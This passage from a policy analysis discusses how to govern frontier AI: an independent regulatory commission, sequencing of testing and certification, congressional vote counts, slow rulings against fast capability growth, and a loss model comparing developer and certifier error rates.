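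A government commission would answer that objection, but the president might be able to dismiss its members. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) favours a body of about five members because several people deliberate better than one. He would like it to be independent to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to make it so after recent Supreme Court rulings. The president could promise not to dismiss members without cause, but nobody could enforce the promise.

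The parts of a combined system also have to be built in the right order. A certifier, for example, can't review findings until there is an agreed standard for the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint "reads as a list of obligations" when its steps have to happen in sequence and depend on prerequisites it doesn't state.

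Congress is unlikely to create a strong body soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes, so it would require about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat agreed. Wiblin thinks incident reporting and "kill switches" might get that much support. California published its own recommendations for legislation on 18 November, including continuing oversight of developers and an emergency response (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

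### Slow rulings and fast models

The EU platform cases took between 10 and about 34 months to reach a first ruling. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, and the UK's AI Security Institute had published a similar figure. At that rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold during the fastest case and more than 300-fold during the slowest. The 300-fold figure is only an extrapolation, because METR's current tests can't reliably measure the longest tasks and the trend may not last. Even the four-month review in the loss model would span one doubling.

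If the threshold is a fixed level of ability, rapid growth also raises *p*, because a larger share of new models crosses it each year. In the example, once about 55% of new models cross, treating every model as having crossed costs less than using the developer and certifier together. A regulator could then impose the basic duties on all frontier models and reserve its testers for exceptions and higher thresholds.

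### Where the model misleads

The losses assigned to misses and false alarms are the most disputed inputs. If a miss counts as a loss of more than about 700 units instead of 100, even the combination with independent evidence does worse than treating every model as having crossed the threshold. Some of Amodei's critics take a position close to that. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". People who think the worst outcome is extinction won't accept a system that misses 4.5% of dangerous models. But a ban would also make the loss from a false alarm much larger, so the formula doesn't settle the argument in their favor.

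Nobody knows the error rates either, because nobody can check a sample of past findings against the truth. The certifier beats the developer in the first table only because the developer there misses 30% of dangerous models. If the developer missed fewer than about 25%, it would beat the certifier. A company could fairly say that its engineers miss fewer than that, and an outsider could not prove otherwise.

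The formula holds each decider's error rates fixed, but deciders respond to one another. A developer that expects a certifier to catch its mistakes may test less thoroughly. If the developer's miss rate rose from 30% to 50%, and the certifier still relied on its data and caught half of the misses, the loss would be 6.7, slightly worse than the 6.4 when the developer decides alone. The developer could instead test more thoroughly if its mistakes, once caught, led to a penalty such as a public correction or a fine.

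The formula counts losses from waiting only when a dangerous model is already in use. Under a review before release, such as Hassabis's 30-day plan, the developer and its customers lose from the delay, even for the four models in five that turn out to be harmless. A lawmaker comparing that plan with a review after release would have to add these losses, and the companies that know how large they are have a reason to exaggerate them.
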